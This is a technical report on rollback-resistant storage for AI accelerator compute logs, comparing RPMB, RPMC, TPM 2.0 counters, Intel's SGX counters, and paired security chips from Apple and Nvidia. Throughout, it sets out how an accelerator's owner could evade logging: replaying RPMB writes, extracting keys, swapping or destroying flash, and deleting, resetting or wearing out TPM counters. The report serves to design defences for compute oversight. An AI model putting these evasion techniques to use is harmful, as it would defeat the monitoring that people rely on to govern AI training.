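The counter stops at 4,294,967,295, after which the device rejects all further writes but still allows reads. An owner who used up the counter would therefore freeze the last log head rather than erase it. The accelerator would then have to stop signing, like a chip that has run out of fuses.

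An RPMB can store the log head as well as a count. The 316-bit record proposed earlier for on-die MRAM fits in one 256-byte block, and alternating between two blocks would solve the crash problem in the same way.

### Writes that arrive late

Western Digital's *Replay Attack Vulnerabilities in RPMB Protocol Applications* (November 2020) disclosed a weakness in the protocol that company researchers Rotem Sela and Brian Mastenbrook had found. The device checks that a write carries the current counter value, but not whether the host has abandoned the write. If a write never reaches the device, it stays valid until another write raises the counter. The host also can't always verify that a reply belongs to its latest request.

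Hatleback (2020), in *Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB) protocol does not adequately defend against replay*, describes how an attacker with physical access could make the host treat a successful write as failed, or treat one piece of data as stored when the device had stored another. The attacker can't invent the substituted data, which has to come from a genuine write. NIST's *CVE-2020-13799* (2020), the official record of the weakness, classes it as an authentication bypass by capture and replay.

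An accelerator's log is at risk when a power cut ends a session and leaves a log head behind. That log head has the same counter value as the first save of the next session, so either could become the stored record. The same problem arises when a drive holds two sealed files with the same number.

Western Digital recommends that hosts change how they start up and handle errors. The library on pkg.go.dev writes a dummy block to an unused part of the RPMB, which raises the counter and invalidates any leftover write. This adds 260 writes over the example chip's life, about one per restart. The accelerator should also read every saved record back with a new nonce before relying on it, even when the device reports a failure.

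The weakness affected the eMMC, UFS and NVMe storage standards, so it wasn't limited to one company's devices. Hatleback lists Google, Intel and MediaTek as affected, and Western Digital also cites advisories from Samsung and Nvidia. At least one vendor confirmed that an attacker could use the weakness to cause a denial of service. Because the fix belongs in the host, an accelerator maker could deliver it as a firmware update without replacing any storage.

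### UFS phones and NVMe drives

UFS is a faster successor to eMMC in phones. Its version of RPMB now differs from eMMC's, according to a post on a TrustedFirmware mailing list. In UFS 4.0, an RPMB message takes 4 kilobytes instead of 512 bytes and has an extra header. There are nine operations instead of seven, and the commands that make up one operation no longer have to run without interruption. Firmware written for either eMMC or UFS therefore won't work with the other without changes.

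NVMe is the usual standard for solid-state drives in servers, so its version of RPMB is the one most likely to be near an AI accelerator already. RPMB is optional in NVMe. A drive that supports it can have several protected areas, called targets, and reports their number, size and authentication method, as ManKier's *nvme_id_ctrl_rpmbs* (2024) shows. Arch Linux's manual page *nvme rpmb* warns that programming a target's key is a one-time, irreversible action.

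An NVMe drive has practical drawbacks for a log. Several accelerators in a server would share it, and each would need its own RPMB target. If there weren't enough targets, one root of trust could keep a record for all the others, as Memoir's managing program does. The server's main processor would carry messages between the accelerators and the drive, so the owner, who controls that processor, could delay or drop them without touching any wires. Western Digital warns about designs in which an untrusted operating system carries out RPMB commands for a trusted component. Drives are also easy to remove, so an honest technician might replace one without knowing that an accelerator depends on it.

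### Counters in serial flash

Accelerator boards usually have a small serial flash chip that stores firmware. Some of these chips include replay-protected monotonic counters (RPMC). Intel published the design in its *Serial Flash Hardening Product External Architecture Specification (EAS)* (2013), and JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, adopted it in *Replay Protected Monotonic Counter (RPMC) for Serial Flash Devices* (2021). Intel designed the counters to protect against attackers who remove the flash chip, replace it, record its signals or put another device between it and the processor.

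An RPMC flash chip has at least four 32-bit counters, each with its own 256-bit root key. At every power-up, the chip derives a working key from the root key and a number sent by the host. To increment a counter, the host sends the counter's expected current value and a tag. The chip adds one only if the tag is correct and the value matches, so it rejects a replayed increment command. To read a counter, the host sends a 96-bit nonce, which the chip includes in its authenticated response.

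Unlike an RPMB, an RPMC protects only a number, so the log head has to stay in a sealed file on the drive. The accelerator needs the same precautions against crashes as with any bare counter.

Winbond's *W25R-JV* product page lists AI servers among the target uses for a current line of RPMC chips with 64 megabits to 1 gigabit of memory. Winbond therefore sees a market in AI servers, but each server contains many boards, and the page doesn't name an accelerator that carries the part. Little public information is available about which flash chips are on current accelerator boards, or about the memory that the H100's CEC uses.

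A board designer could probably switch to RPMC flash without much trouble. One of Winbond's chips comes in an eight-pad package measuring 8 by 6 millimetres and also accepts ordinary serial flash commands. But the host must also support the counter commands, and JEDEC expects changes to the flash controller as well as the flash. For accelerators already in use, someone would have to replace the flash chip and install a key under the verifier's supervision, and the accelerator's firmware would have to be able to send the counter commands.

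PC makers also have a version that doesn't need special flash. Intel's *RPMC Support Using eSPI OOB (eRPMC) Architecture Specification* (2025) moves the counters into a board's embedded controller, a small processor that handles tasks such as power management. The specification supports up to 256 counters and requires each command to finish within 100 milliseconds. The controller's firmware enforces the counting, so a flaw in that firmware could undo the protection.

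### Enough counts for every second

Even if the example accelerator saved its log every second for five years, it would use only a small part of a 32-bit counter. Flash wear is a tighter limit. Winbond's *W25R256JV 3V 256M-bit Serial Flash Memory with Dual/Quad SPI & RPMC* (2018) lists an endurance of more than 100,000 erase cycles. If every save erased the same sector, saving once a minute would reach 100,000 cycles in about ten weeks.

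Flash can change a bit from 1 to 0 without an erase, so a chip can count by marking one new bit for each increment, as fuse-based counters do, and erase the sector only when every bit is used. A 4-kilobyte sector has 32,768 bits, so it can record that many increments between erases. The table compares this method with erasing the sector at every increment.

| Log head saved | Updates in five years | Share of a 32-bit counter | Erases, if every update needs one | Erases, at one bit per count |
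|---|---|---|---|---|
| At each weekly restart | 260 | 0.000006% | 260 | None |
| Daily | 1,825 | 0.00004% | 1,825 | None |
| Hourly | 43,800 | 0.001% | 43,800 | 1 |
| Every minute | 2,628,000 | 0.06% | 2,628,000 | 80 |
| Every second | 157,680,000 | 3.7% | 157,680,000 | 4,812 |

Winbond's timings suggest that its chip works in a similar way. An increment usually takes 80 microseconds, but one that involves "counter switching" takes about 75 milliseconds and can take 250. The slow increments are probably those that erase a sector.

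RPMC makers may still set a lower limit on how often a counter can rise. Each chip reports an update interval, which Intel defines as 5 seconds multiplied by a power of two. A chip rated for 5 seconds could increment its counter about 31.5 million times in five years, enough for saves every minute but not every second. A chip rated for a longer interval might not support even one save per minute, so an accelerator designer would have to check the rating.

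Software can impose much stricter limits. For small trusted programs on its PC platform, Intel allows 100 counter increments or resets per "epoch" to limit flash wear. Removing the board's coin battery erases these counters unless they are stored in replay-protected serial flash. An owner could remove the battery in a minute, so a log must not depend on counters stored without that protection.

An RPMB stores 256 bytes of new data with each write, so it can't reduce wear by marking single bits. Some controllers spread writes over many blocks, but endurance depends on the product. If the accelerator saves at least once a minute, its maker would need an endurance figure from the storage maker that covers the RPMB specifically.

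### CRISP

*CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) uses an eMMC RPMB as the model counter for protecting cloud programs that run in Intel SGX. The paper compares the RPMB with three alternatives, including ROTE, in which a group of machines keeps the counter.

| Counter | Usage limit | Time to write | Time to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | 1.05 million | 80–250 ms | 60–140 ms |
| TPM | 300,000 to 1.4 million | About 25 ms | About 15 ms |
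| ROTE with four servers | Unlimited | 1–3 ms | About 15 ms |
| eMMC RPMB | 4.29 billion | 19.97 ms | 3.8 ms |

The RPMB limit in this table is the largest number the counter can hold, not a measured endurance. A program that wrote continuously at 20 milliseconds per write would reach it in 2.7 years, if the flash lasted that long. Hartono and colleagues therefore let operators slow the counter. The counter would last 13.6 years at one increment every 100 milliseconds. An accelerator that saved once a second would keep the RPMB busy only 2% of the time.

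CRISP encrypts a program's files and ties each saved version to a counter value. Like Speicher, it lets the program run ahead of the counter and protects a batch of saves with one increment. An attacker can roll back the saves in a batch until the increment finishes, which may take 40 milliseconds with an RPMB. The example accelerator performs 4 × 10¹³ operations in that time, fewer than it would lose between saves on any of the schedules above. If that risk is unacceptable, a program can have CRISP wait for the counter to catch up before the program sends anything out.

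To measure the overhead, Hartono and colleagues simulated an RPMB with the timings in their table. They ran MariaDB, a widely used database, on a benchmark that imitates an online shop. With increments limited to one every 100 milliseconds and other tuning, it ran at 83% of the speed of an unprotected database. Without the tuning, it ran at about 22%. A single-threaded program that constantly wrote to disk fell to 31% of its throughput without waiting when it waited for the counter after 1% of its writes. An identity server that wrote less often showed almost no slowdown, even when it waited after 20% of its saves. An accelerator log is more like the identity server, because it needs few saves and the chip can keep computing during each one.

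Copying CRISP's recovery rules would be a mistake, though. If a program crashes after saving its new state but before the counter increases, CRISP can't restart it from that state. The operator can delete the files and start over with a new counter in the same device. A database operator would rarely want to do this, but an accelerator's owner could do it to discard the log.

### Who writes the key

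Replay protection in both kinds of flash depends on who installs the shared key and where. CRISP assumes that the installation is fully trusted, and Hartono and colleagues conclude that, under that assumption, a user can detect replacement of the counter hardware. An accelerator's maker has to ensure that the assumption holds.

The accelerator can derive the key each time it starts, so it doesn't need to store a separate copy. Chip Security Notes describes how OP-TEE, an open-source trusted execution environment, does this for eMMC. OP-TEE computes a keyed hash of the storage device's identity number, using a secret unique to the processor. An accelerator could use a secret in its fuses the same way. Each storage device would get a different key, and learning one key wouldn't reveal the secret.

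Installing the key is the most exposed step. In both RPMB and RPMC, the key itself crosses the wires to the storage device unprotected, because the two sides don't yet share a secret that could protect it. Whoever assembles the board should therefore install the key where nobody can record the signals, before the owner receives the board.

The accelerator then needs a permanent record that it has been paired with a storage device, for which one fuse is enough. Once that fuse is burned, the root of trust should not install a key in any storage device. Otherwise, an owner could replace the original device with an unprovisioned one, and the accelerator would set it up with a counter at zero. If the owner was also recording the signals on the wires, they would learn the new key. OpenBMC's *rpmb.c*, a storage driver in open-source server firmware, recognises an error code for an RPMB without a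 key. An accelerator that has already been paired should stop signing if it receives that code.

A leaked key defeats the protection even though the counter still can't go down. The owner could read the current count and send a valid write containing an old log head. With RPMC, the owner could put a device between the accelerator and the flash chip that returns whatever count matches the old file. *Exploiting RPMB authentication in a closed source TEE implementation* (2024) describes how researchers recovered the key from a finished smartphone, even though the phone's maker had installed the key in a secure environment at the factory. Both sides of the link hold the key, so both have to protect it. The accelerator should compute the key and the tags inside its root of trust, where ordinary firmware can't read them, and its maker should test whether anyone can extract the key from the storage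 device.

### Replacing or destroying the flash

If the owner replaces the storage device with one that already has a key, its responses fail the check because it doesn't hold the accelerator's key. A device moved from another accelerator fails for the same reason. The SD Association's *Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB)* similarly says that memory cards with this feature are expected mainly in products that pair specific cards with specific hosts.

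Destroying the flash device removes the only proof of which log is current, though it doesn't restore an old log. The accelerator then has to stop signing, and an honest owner whose flash device has failed loses the use of an expensive machine. The maker could install a new device and key under the verifier's supervision, but the log would have a gap after the last log head the verifier received.

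An owner might destroy flash chips and claim that they had failed. If one in a thousand failed naturally each year, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would have 100 genuine failures annually. Another 100 false reports might not look suspicious at first. If each hid 30 days of work, together they would hide 2.6 × 10²³ operations, about a fortieth of a 10²⁵-operation training run. The verifier could limit this by collecting log heads more often and keeping the failed parts for examination.

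An owner who expects inspections would have trouble hiding a replaced flash chip if inspectors checked the chip itself, but solder repairs on the board are easier to explain than a cut accelerator package. A replacement chip gains the owner nothing without the key, so careful installation and a simple board inspection may be enough.

An owner who doesn't have to hide tampering could also attack the flash memory directly. Inside an eMMC package, a controller enforces the counter, but the data is stored in ordinary flash. With laboratory equipment, the owner could open the package, copy the memory, and later restore the old contents, including the counter. The controller would then return correctly authenticated but outdated data. To resist this, the storage maker would have to keep the counter where the owner couldn't restore an old value, which the RPMB protocol alone doesn't ensure.

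## TPM counters and Intel's SGX counters

Unlike an eMMC package, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) combines the counter, the keys and the processor that checks commands in one tamper-resistant chip. Most PC and server motherboards have a TPM, and Memoir used one too. PC makers had been installing TPMs for more than a decade when *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) described the second version of the standard. A server with AI accelerators therefore probably already has a monotonic counter, though it wasn't installed for the accelerators.

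AMI's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) 2.0 Brief Introduction* distinguishes three kinds of TPM: discrete TPMs, which are separate chips built to resist tampering; integrated TPMs, which are not built to resist it; and firmware TPMs, which are software on a processor that also does other work. A firmware TPM has to store its counters in outside memory, so it can have the same rollback problem as the accelerator. A log should rely only on a discrete TPM.

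### Why deleting the counter doesn't help

The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the TPM 2.0 specification, requires every TPM to have nonvolatile memory in which users can define storage spaces. One type of space is a 64-bit counter, and the only command that changes its value increments it. At one increment a second, the counter would take 585 billion years to overflow.

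Anyone with the right authorisation can delete a counter and create another with the same name. If the new one started at zero, an owner could use this to roll back the log. The TPM therefore stores the highest value that any deleted counter had reached and starts new counters above it. *NV Indexes* explains that this covers every counter the TPM has ever held. If the accelerator's counter is at 12, an owner who deletes and recreates it gets 13 or more. All of the accelerator's existing files then look out of date, including the latest.

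Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* lists Version 185, from March 2026, as the current edition of the specification. Chips on sale follow older editions. For example, the TPM described in Infineon's *OPTIGA™ TPM SLB9672 TPM 2.0 FW15.xx Datasheet* (2024) complies with the 2019 revision.

TPM 1.2, the previous generation, was much more restrictive. Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues explained in *Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects using a TPM* (2006) that a TPM 1.2 chip needed to hold only four counters and allowed software to increment only one of them between restarts. An owner could have blocked an accelerator's saves by incrementing a different counter first. The specification also let manufacturers limit increments to one every five seconds, to protect the memory from wear. TPM 2.0 chips can still refuse writes that come too fast, and Android's copy of the reference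 code has an error code for this.

### How an accelerator would use it

The accelerator must know that it is talking to the right TPM and that nobody has changed the messages on the way. TPM 2.0 has authenticated sessions for this. Before delivery, the accelerator's maker would burn a fingerprint of the TPM's public key into the accelerator's fuses and create a counter in the TPM that can be incremented only with a secret the accelerator can derive from its own key. The accelerator could then use the counter as follows.

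1. At start-up, the root of trust picks a random number, encrypts it with the TPM's public key and sends it. Only that TPM can decrypt it, so the two sides can derive a session key that the owner doesn't know.
2. The root of trust reads the counter, sending a nonce with the command. The TPM returns the value, say 11, with an authentication tag that covers the nonce. The root of trust loads S₁₁ and rejects any file with a lower number.
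3. To save, it seals the log head together with the number 12, writes the file to the drive and reads it back.
4. It then orders the TPM to increment the counter, and reads the new value to confirm that it is 12.

Like any bare counter, this one doesn't identify a particular file, so the accelerator should save and increment twice at every start to invalidate any files left over from a crash.

Sarmenta and colleagues described binding an electronic wallet's state to a counter in the same way, so that a customer can't spend money and then restore an old signed balance.

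A TPM could also store the log head. TPM 2.0 has a type of space where the TPM hashes the old content together with new data, the same operation that links log entries. With this space, the accelerator could recover from a crash as Memoir does. An ordinary data space would be riskier because a delayed write could replace the latest log head with an older one, whereas a delayed increment can only raise a counter. This could happen if the accelerator restarts while the TPM stays on, since a write that the owner held back from the previous session may still be valid.

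### The TPM's clock

The verifier can also check the TPM directly. It sends a nonce, which the TPM signs together with the counter value, so the verifier can compare that value with the accelerator's log. The signed statement also includes a clock, which runs while the TPM has power, and a count of the TPM's resets.

The TPM's clock would help expose a false claim that a server was off, which a log that counts only restarts could miss. If an owner hid a job that ran from Thursday to Sunday by claiming that the power was off, the clock would still have advanced by about four days, and software can set it forward but not back. In the Trusted Computing Group's worst case, the owner makes the clock run 32.5% slow, but it would still advance by 2.7 days. This would prove only that the server was on, so the owner could still claim that the accelerator was idle.

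An owner could keep the clock from advancing by repeatedly cutting the TPM's power before it saves the time. The specification allows up to 70 minutes between saves. iPXE, an open-source program for starting computers over a network, includes a TPM header file that sets the interval at about four seconds. Each power cut adds one to the reset count. To protect users' privacy, the TPM obscures that count when it signs with most kinds of key, so the verifier would have to request a signature from a key that shows it. Clearing the TPM returns the count to zero, which a verifier with an earlier statement would notice.

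### Orderly counters

To save time and reduce wear, TPM 2.0 offers "orderly" counters, which keep their current value in RAM. The TPM copies the value to nonvolatile memory when software announces a shutdown and whenever it reaches a multiple of a fixed number. Android's *NV Increment* shows this check in the reference code. The number is 256 in iPXE's header file, but manufacturers can choose any power of two from 2 to about 4.3 billion.

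Suppose the TPM last saved the counter at 768, and the counter has reached 1,000 when the power fails. When the TPM restarts, it has only the saved value of 768. It sets the counter to 1,023, the highest value the counter could have reached without another save, so the counter may skip values but never repeats one.

The jump only makes a total too high, but it leaves a log's latest file numbered 1,000 while the counter is at 1,023. If the accelerator requires an exact match, every power cut locks out an honest owner. If it accepts any file numbered 768 or higher, a dishonest owner can choose from as many as 256 files. The owner can also cause the jump at will, because the owner controls the software that announces shutdowns.

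The amount the owner could hide this way depends on how often the accelerator saves. At one save a second, 256 saves cover a little over four minutes, or 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is less than an ordinary counter leaves exposed with hourly saves. At one save an hour, they cover almost 11 days, which is longer than the example chip runs between restarts. An orderly counter is therefore useful only for very frequent saves. The accelerator should also read the multiple from the TPM and not rely on the counter if the multiple is large.

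### Speed and wear

Sarmenta and colleagues timed a Broadcom TPM 1.2 chip in an HP DC7600 desktop in 2006. An increment took about 0.4 seconds, or 1.4 seconds with a signed record of the command, and the chip accepted only one such command every 2.1 seconds. Later figures are much faster. Gregor, Ozga and colleagues (2020), in *Trust Management as a Service*, cite about ten increments a second for TPMs, and the CRISP paper's figure of 25 milliseconds per write would allow 40 a second. All of these chips are fast enough for a log saved every minute, but the 2006 chip is too slow for one saved every second.

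The estimates of wear are harder to reconcile. Gregor and colleagues cite the same 300,000 to 1.4 million writes as the CRISP paper. The slides for *Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects Using a TPM* (2006) describe the limit of one increment every five seconds as "good for 7 years", which would be 44 million increments. The estimates may differ because some manufacturers spread the writes over many memory cells. An accelerator maker would need a tested figure for the exact chip.

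The table shows how long the example accelerator could use each counter before the counter's memory wore out. The endurance figure for Intel's SGX counters comes from measurements in 2017. The orderly counters save at every multiple of 256 and at each weekly shutdown.

| Counter and assumed endurance | One save a day | One save an hour | One save a minute | One save a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
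| TPM, 300,000 writes | 820 years | 34 years | 7 months | 3.5 days |
| TPM, 1.4 million writes | Over 1,000 years | 160 years | 2.7 years | 16 days |
| Intel SGX, 1.05 million writes | Over 1,000 years | 120 years | 2 years | 12 days |
| Orderly TPM, 300,000 writes | Over 1,000 years | Over 1,000 years | 140 years | 2.4 years |
| Orderly TPM, 1.4 million writes | Over 1,000 years | Over 1,000 years | 660 years | 11 years |

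An ordinary TPM counter would last five years with hourly saves, but not with saves every minute. With saves every second, only an orderly counter on the more durable memory would last that long.

A server often holds eight accelerators, which would share one TPM. If each saved hourly, they would make 350,400 increments in five years, more than the lower estimate allows if all eight counters wear out the same cells. One increment could cover all eight if the accelerators saved together. Sarmenta and colleagues proposed a suitable structure, a tree of hashes with a separate virtual counter at the end of each branch. The TPM protects only the top hash, which changes whenever a counter below it changes. They estimated that each operation would take about 1.7 seconds for a tree with room for four billion counters. TPM 1.2 lacked the command they needed, but the root of trust in one of the accelerators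 could maintain a small tree itself.

### Intel's counters for SGX

Enclaves, the programs that run inside Intel SGX, have the same rollback problem as the accelerator, so Intel provided a counter service. The service stored the counters outside the processor, in the flash chip that also holds the computer's start-up code. Enclaves reached the counters through the management engine, a small separate processor in Intel's chipset.

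Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) tested the SGX counter service in *ROTE*. Each increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds, depending on the computer model, and the memory became unusable after about 1.05 million writes. The CRISP paper gives the same figures. A program that incremented its counter every 250 milliseconds would wear out the memory in three days.

They also found that reinstalling Intel's supporting software or removing the motherboard's battery deleted all the counters. An enclave that treated a missing counter as a sign of its first start would then accept an old file. After a reinstallation, the software had to contact an Intel server before the counters would work again, which would be a problem in a data centre without an internet connection. Because of these limits, Matetic and colleagues designed a replacement in which a group of machines keeps the counters.

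In 2020, Gregor and colleagues measured 13 increments a second, or about 77 milliseconds each, on a Dell PowerEdge R330 server with an Intel Xeon E3-1270 v6 processor. That speed is close to the fastest result from 2017. Other researchers had found between 4 and 17 increments a second. At 13 a second, 1.05 million writes would take less than a day.

PALÆMON, which gives other programs their passwords and keys, increments the slow counter only once per start. Its database stores a version number. At start-up, PALÆMON exits if this number differs from the counter. Otherwise it raises the counter by one, which leaves the database's number one behind while the service runs. Only a normal shutdown makes the two match again, so PALÆMON won't start from a copy of the database made mid-session. With this method, the example accelerator would need 260 increments in five years, however often it saves.

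But after a crash the database is still a step behind the counter, so PALÆMON treats every crash as an attack. Gregor and colleagues accept this because they expect well-maintained machines with backup power, and another copy of the service that can take over. An accelerator has no second copy of its log. Its owner could also deliberately cut the power to make the log unusable.

PALÆMON has a better rule for the programs it serves. In "strict mode", a program that stopped without reporting its final state can restart only after the parties involved approve it. A verifier could do the same for accelerators by examining the last log it can find before unlocking the chip. If a tenth of restarts followed a crash, 100,000 accelerators would need about 1,400 approvals a day. Software could handle most of these, and people could investigate owners who need unusually many approvals.

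### What Intel recommends instead

Intel removed the service from all Linux computers, starting with version 2.9 of its SGX development kit. Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, a support article last reviewed in August 2021, doesn't give a reason, though wear and accidental deletion were known problems before the removal. The counters remained available on Windows 10, but SGX servers mostly run Linux.

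According to the article, some cloud providers use a TPM for counters and a remote or central source for trusted time. In its instructions for developers, an ordinary program outside the enclave calls the TPM and passes back the result, but no step checks that the result came from the TPM. Without an authenticated session, whoever controls the computer could make the outside program return any number, so these steps alone wouldn't stop a rollback.

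Intel's withdrawal of the service also shows why an accelerator log that has to work for five years shouldn't depend on a counter service that another company can drop in its next software release.

### The bus and the host

An accelerator normally has no direct connection to the TPM. It sends its messages to the server's main processor, which passes them on over a motherboard bus. Older computers use the Low Pin Count bus for this, and Infineon's current chip uses SPI, which also connects many flash chips. The owner controls the main processor's software and can attach equipment to the bus. An authenticated session prevents the owner from using either to forge messages or replay old replies, because doing so would require the session key. The owner can still block messages, so an accelerator that can't reach its TPM has to stop signing.

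The owner could also reset the TPM while the accelerator keeps running. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Main Part 3 Commands* (2011), part of the TPM 1.2 specification, requires computer makers to ensure that the TPM never resets without the rest of the machine, but that requirement doesn't bind an owner with access to the wires. A reset doesn't lower a counter in nonvolatile memory, but it ends the session, so the accelerator detects the reset and has to open a new session. The reset also causes an orderly counter to jump and clears the temporary registers that Memoir-Opt relies on.

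A bigger difficulty is that the host's firmware and administrator control the TPM's settings. They hold the authorisations to create and delete storage spaces or clear the whole chip, so the owner can delete the accelerator's counter even if the accelerator uses an authenticated session. The specification allows spaces that nobody can ever delete, but only if the TPM supports this option and someone with the firmware's authorisation creates the space that way. The server maker would have to do this before delivery.

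Even then, the owner could wear out the memory by incrementing other counters. At ten increments a second, 300,000 writes take a little over eight hours. Like deletion, wearing out the memory can't make an old log valid, but it can make the current log unusable and leave the owner with an accelerator that won't sign.

The accelerator can detect a replaced TPM because its fuses store a fingerprint of the original TPM's key. A replacement has a different key, so it can't decrypt the accelerator's first message. Without the fingerprint, an authenticated session wouldn't protect against replacement, because the accelerator could open one with any TPM the owner chose.

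The fingerprint also ties the accelerator to one motherboard. Honest owners replace failed motherboards and move accelerators between servers, so the verifier needs a way to approve a new TPM. If the new fingerprint were kept in a sealed file, an owner who still had the old TPM could reconnect it and restore the old files without detection, because every number would match. To prevent this, the accelerator could burn one fuse at each approved change and include the number of burned fuses in the sealed file, though ten spare fuses would allow only ten changes.

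An owner who extracted the TPM's private key could build a device that returns any count. Infineon's chip is certified to resist attackers with "moderate" capabilities, and a government laboratory may exceed that. Extracting the key would probably damage the TPM, but inspectors might look only at the accelerator and miss the damage elsewhere in the server.

An accelerator maker could avoid many of these problems by putting a separate TPM on the accelerator's board. The maker would then hold the authorisations, the host's software couldn't use up the TPM's memory, and the two chips would stay together when the accelerator moved to another server. The owner could still reach the wires between the chips, so the accelerator would still need the authenticated session and the recorded fingerprint.

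## Security chips paired with a processor, and Apple's Secure Storage Component

Instead of a TPM, a maker can add a security chip to the accelerator's board that serves only one processor, and pair the two at the factory. Apple has sold phones built this way since 2018. Like AI accelerators, the phones' processors use leading-edge manufacturing processes, so Apple keeps the most sensitive changing data on a small second chip.

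### Apple's second chip

The root of trust in Apple's processors is the Secure Enclave, an isolated part of the die that handles passcodes, fingerprints and encryption keys. *The Secure Enclave*, a chapter of Apple's security guide, explains that this part of the die has no storage of its own. Its fuses hold a secret key that it generated itself during manufacturing, so neither Apple nor its suppliers have a copy. The Secure Enclave keeps data that has to change in a separate memory, connected by a dedicated bus that only it can use.

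Up to the A11 processor, this memory was an EEPROM, a small rewritable chip with no security features, protected only by its wiring. An attacker who reached the wires could presumably have copied the contents, even if encrypted, and written them back later. Since the A12, Apple has used the Secure Storage Component instead. It has permanent start-up code, a random number generator, a key unique to each chip, cryptographic circuits and physical tamper detection. All the keys to the user's data depend on random values stored in it.

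Apple pairs each Secure Storage Component with one Secure Enclave. Only that Secure Enclave can access the values stored in it, using an encrypted and authenticated protocol. Apple doesn't explain how the factory sets up the pairing or which keys protect the link. *iOS Platform Security* (Draschbacher, 2024) notes that Apple also pairs the Secure Enclave with the phone's face and fingerprint sensors.

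### Counter lockboxes

Devices that Apple first released in autumn 2020 or later have a second-generation Secure Storage Component, which adds "counter lockboxes" to limit passcode guesses. Each lockbox holds a 128-bit salt (a random number mixed into its calculations), a 128-bit value for checking the passcode, an 8-bit count of attempts and an 8-bit maximum.

To create a lockbox, the Secure Enclave combines the user's passcode with its own fused key and sends the result to the storage chip, along with the maximum. The storage chip picks the salt. From the salt, its own key and the value it received, it computes the check value, which it keeps, and a second secret, which it returns. The phone needs this second secret to decrypt the user's data. Apple describes what happens at each later attempt:

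1. The Secure Enclave sends a value derived from the passcode that the user typed.
2. The storage chip adds one to the count before it checks anything.
3. If the count is now above the maximum, the chip erases the lockbox, and the data it protected is lost.
4. Otherwise, the chip recomputes the check value. If it matches, the chip returns the secret and sets the count back to zero. If not, the higher count stays.

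Counting first defeats the power-cut attack on password checkers that Parno and colleagues described.

A lockbox wouldn't work as a log counter, because its count can't go above 255 and returns to zero after every correct passcode. But the count changes about as often as a log counter would. If someone enters a passcode ten times a day and each correct entry changes the count twice, it changes 36,500 times in five years, compared with 43,800 for a log saved every hour. Apple doesn't say how many writes the chip can endure.

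### What Apple documents about replay

Apple uses the term "anti-replay" for two protections. One covers the Secure Enclave's working memory, which is in ordinary DRAM outside the enclave. From the A11 onwards, each block of this memory has a number that changes with every write, and a tree of check values links the numbers to SRAM inside the Secure Enclave. This stops an attacker from putting back an old block, but only while the power is on.

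The other protection has to survive a power cut, so it uses the separate storage chip. Apple lists events that should make older data unusable, such as changing the passcode, adding or removing a fingerprint or payment card, and erasing the device.

Apple doesn't document how the storage chip makes old data useless. The user's keys depend on random values in that chip, so it may overwrite one of them at each event, which would leave older copies unreadable. An accelerator could protect its log files the same way by sealing each one with a new key kept in the second chip. Storing the 256-bit log head there instead would take no more space than the key and would also give the verifier a value to check the log against.

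Apple put the second-generation Secure Storage Component in new devices even if they used the older A12 or A13 processor. iClarified's *Apple Quietly Upgraded A12 and A13 Chips Last Fall* (2021) quotes a Twitter user, Andrew Pantyukhin, who concluded that there must have been a serious security reason for the change. That is plausible, but Apple's account gives only the date and the new function.

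### The chips beside Nvidia's processors

The H100's CEC chip provides firmware rollback protection, from which Petrie inferred the presence of some secure nonvolatile memory. According to Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL card (2024), the chip also handles firmware updates and recovery, and sends a remote verifier evidence of what firmware is installed.

Some of the secure memory may be on the GPU itself. During a shortage of CEC1712 chips, Nvidia offered versions of the A100 80GB and five other cards from the generation before the H100 without the chip. According to Nvidia's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, these cards kept their firmware rollback protection because the GPU has its own root of trust. They therefore had some other protected memory, probably fuses. The H100 GPU also has its own root of trust, which starts from permanent code on the chip,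 according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. Nvidia burns a private identity key into each H100's fuses.

The CEC also has rewritable memory. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article, names a firmware file that identifies the chip used with the H100 SXM5 as CEC1736. Microchip's *CEC173X-TFLX Real Time Platform Root of Trust Controller* (2024) describes a standard version of this family with 2 or 4 megabytes of internal flash. Another Microchip sheet lists 8 kilobits of one-time memory. Even if all of it were free, writing one bit an hour would use it up in less than a year.

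The flash could hold a log for much longer. If Nvidia's firmware left 64 kilobytes free, the chip could write 1,638 of the 316-bit records proposed for on-die MRAM, at 40 bytes each, before reusing any space. Saving hourly for five years would erase each part of this area 27 times. Saving every second over the same period would erase it about 96,000 times, close to the 100,000 cycles that Winbond promises for its serial flash, so the maker would need an endurance figure for the CEC's own memory.

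Nvidia still uses separate security chips in newer systems. In its GB200-generation switch trays, they protect the management controller, the main processor, a programmable logic chip and the switch chips. Each security chip keeps its own firmware in internal flash. A verifier can send a nonce and receive signed measurements. According to Nvidia's *eRoT Measurements*, these include a hash of the anti-rollback fuses for both the security chip and the part it protects. Nvidia's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* lists similar chips for a server's management controller and start-up firmware.

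These measurements are about firmware versions, and a verifier can compare them with reference values that Nvidia publishes. A log head differs on every accelerator, so there is no published value to compare it with. The security chip would have to report the log head itself.

An accelerator maker could also use an open design such as Earl Grey, OpenTitan's stand-alone chip. Earl Grey has its own flash, and a verifier can examine its published design.

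### A paired chip for the log

Pairing has to happen before the owner receives the board. Each chip generates a key pair, sends the public key to the other chip, and never releases the private key. Each then burns a fingerprint of the other's public key into its fuses. Both chips can compute the same secret, each by combining its own private key with the other's public key. Someone who records the signals in the factory doesn't learn this secret, but could learn an RPMB key, which crosses the wires unprotected. The factory still has to make sure that the public keys come from the right two chips.

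Suppose the accelerator restarts after week 11.

1. The two chips exchange nonces and derive a session key from the nonces and the shared secret.
2. The partner returns its latest record, which holds the number 11 and the log head for week 11. The root of trust loads S₁₁ and would reject S₁₀.
3. To save new work, the root of trust writes the next sealed file to the drive, reads it back, and sends the partner the new log head with the number 12.
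4. The partner checks that 12 is one more than its stored number, writes the new record over the older of two slots, and confirms.

As with on-die MRAM, the accelerator keeps the previous file until the new record is complete, in case the power fails. A delayed write from an earlier session fails because the session key has changed.

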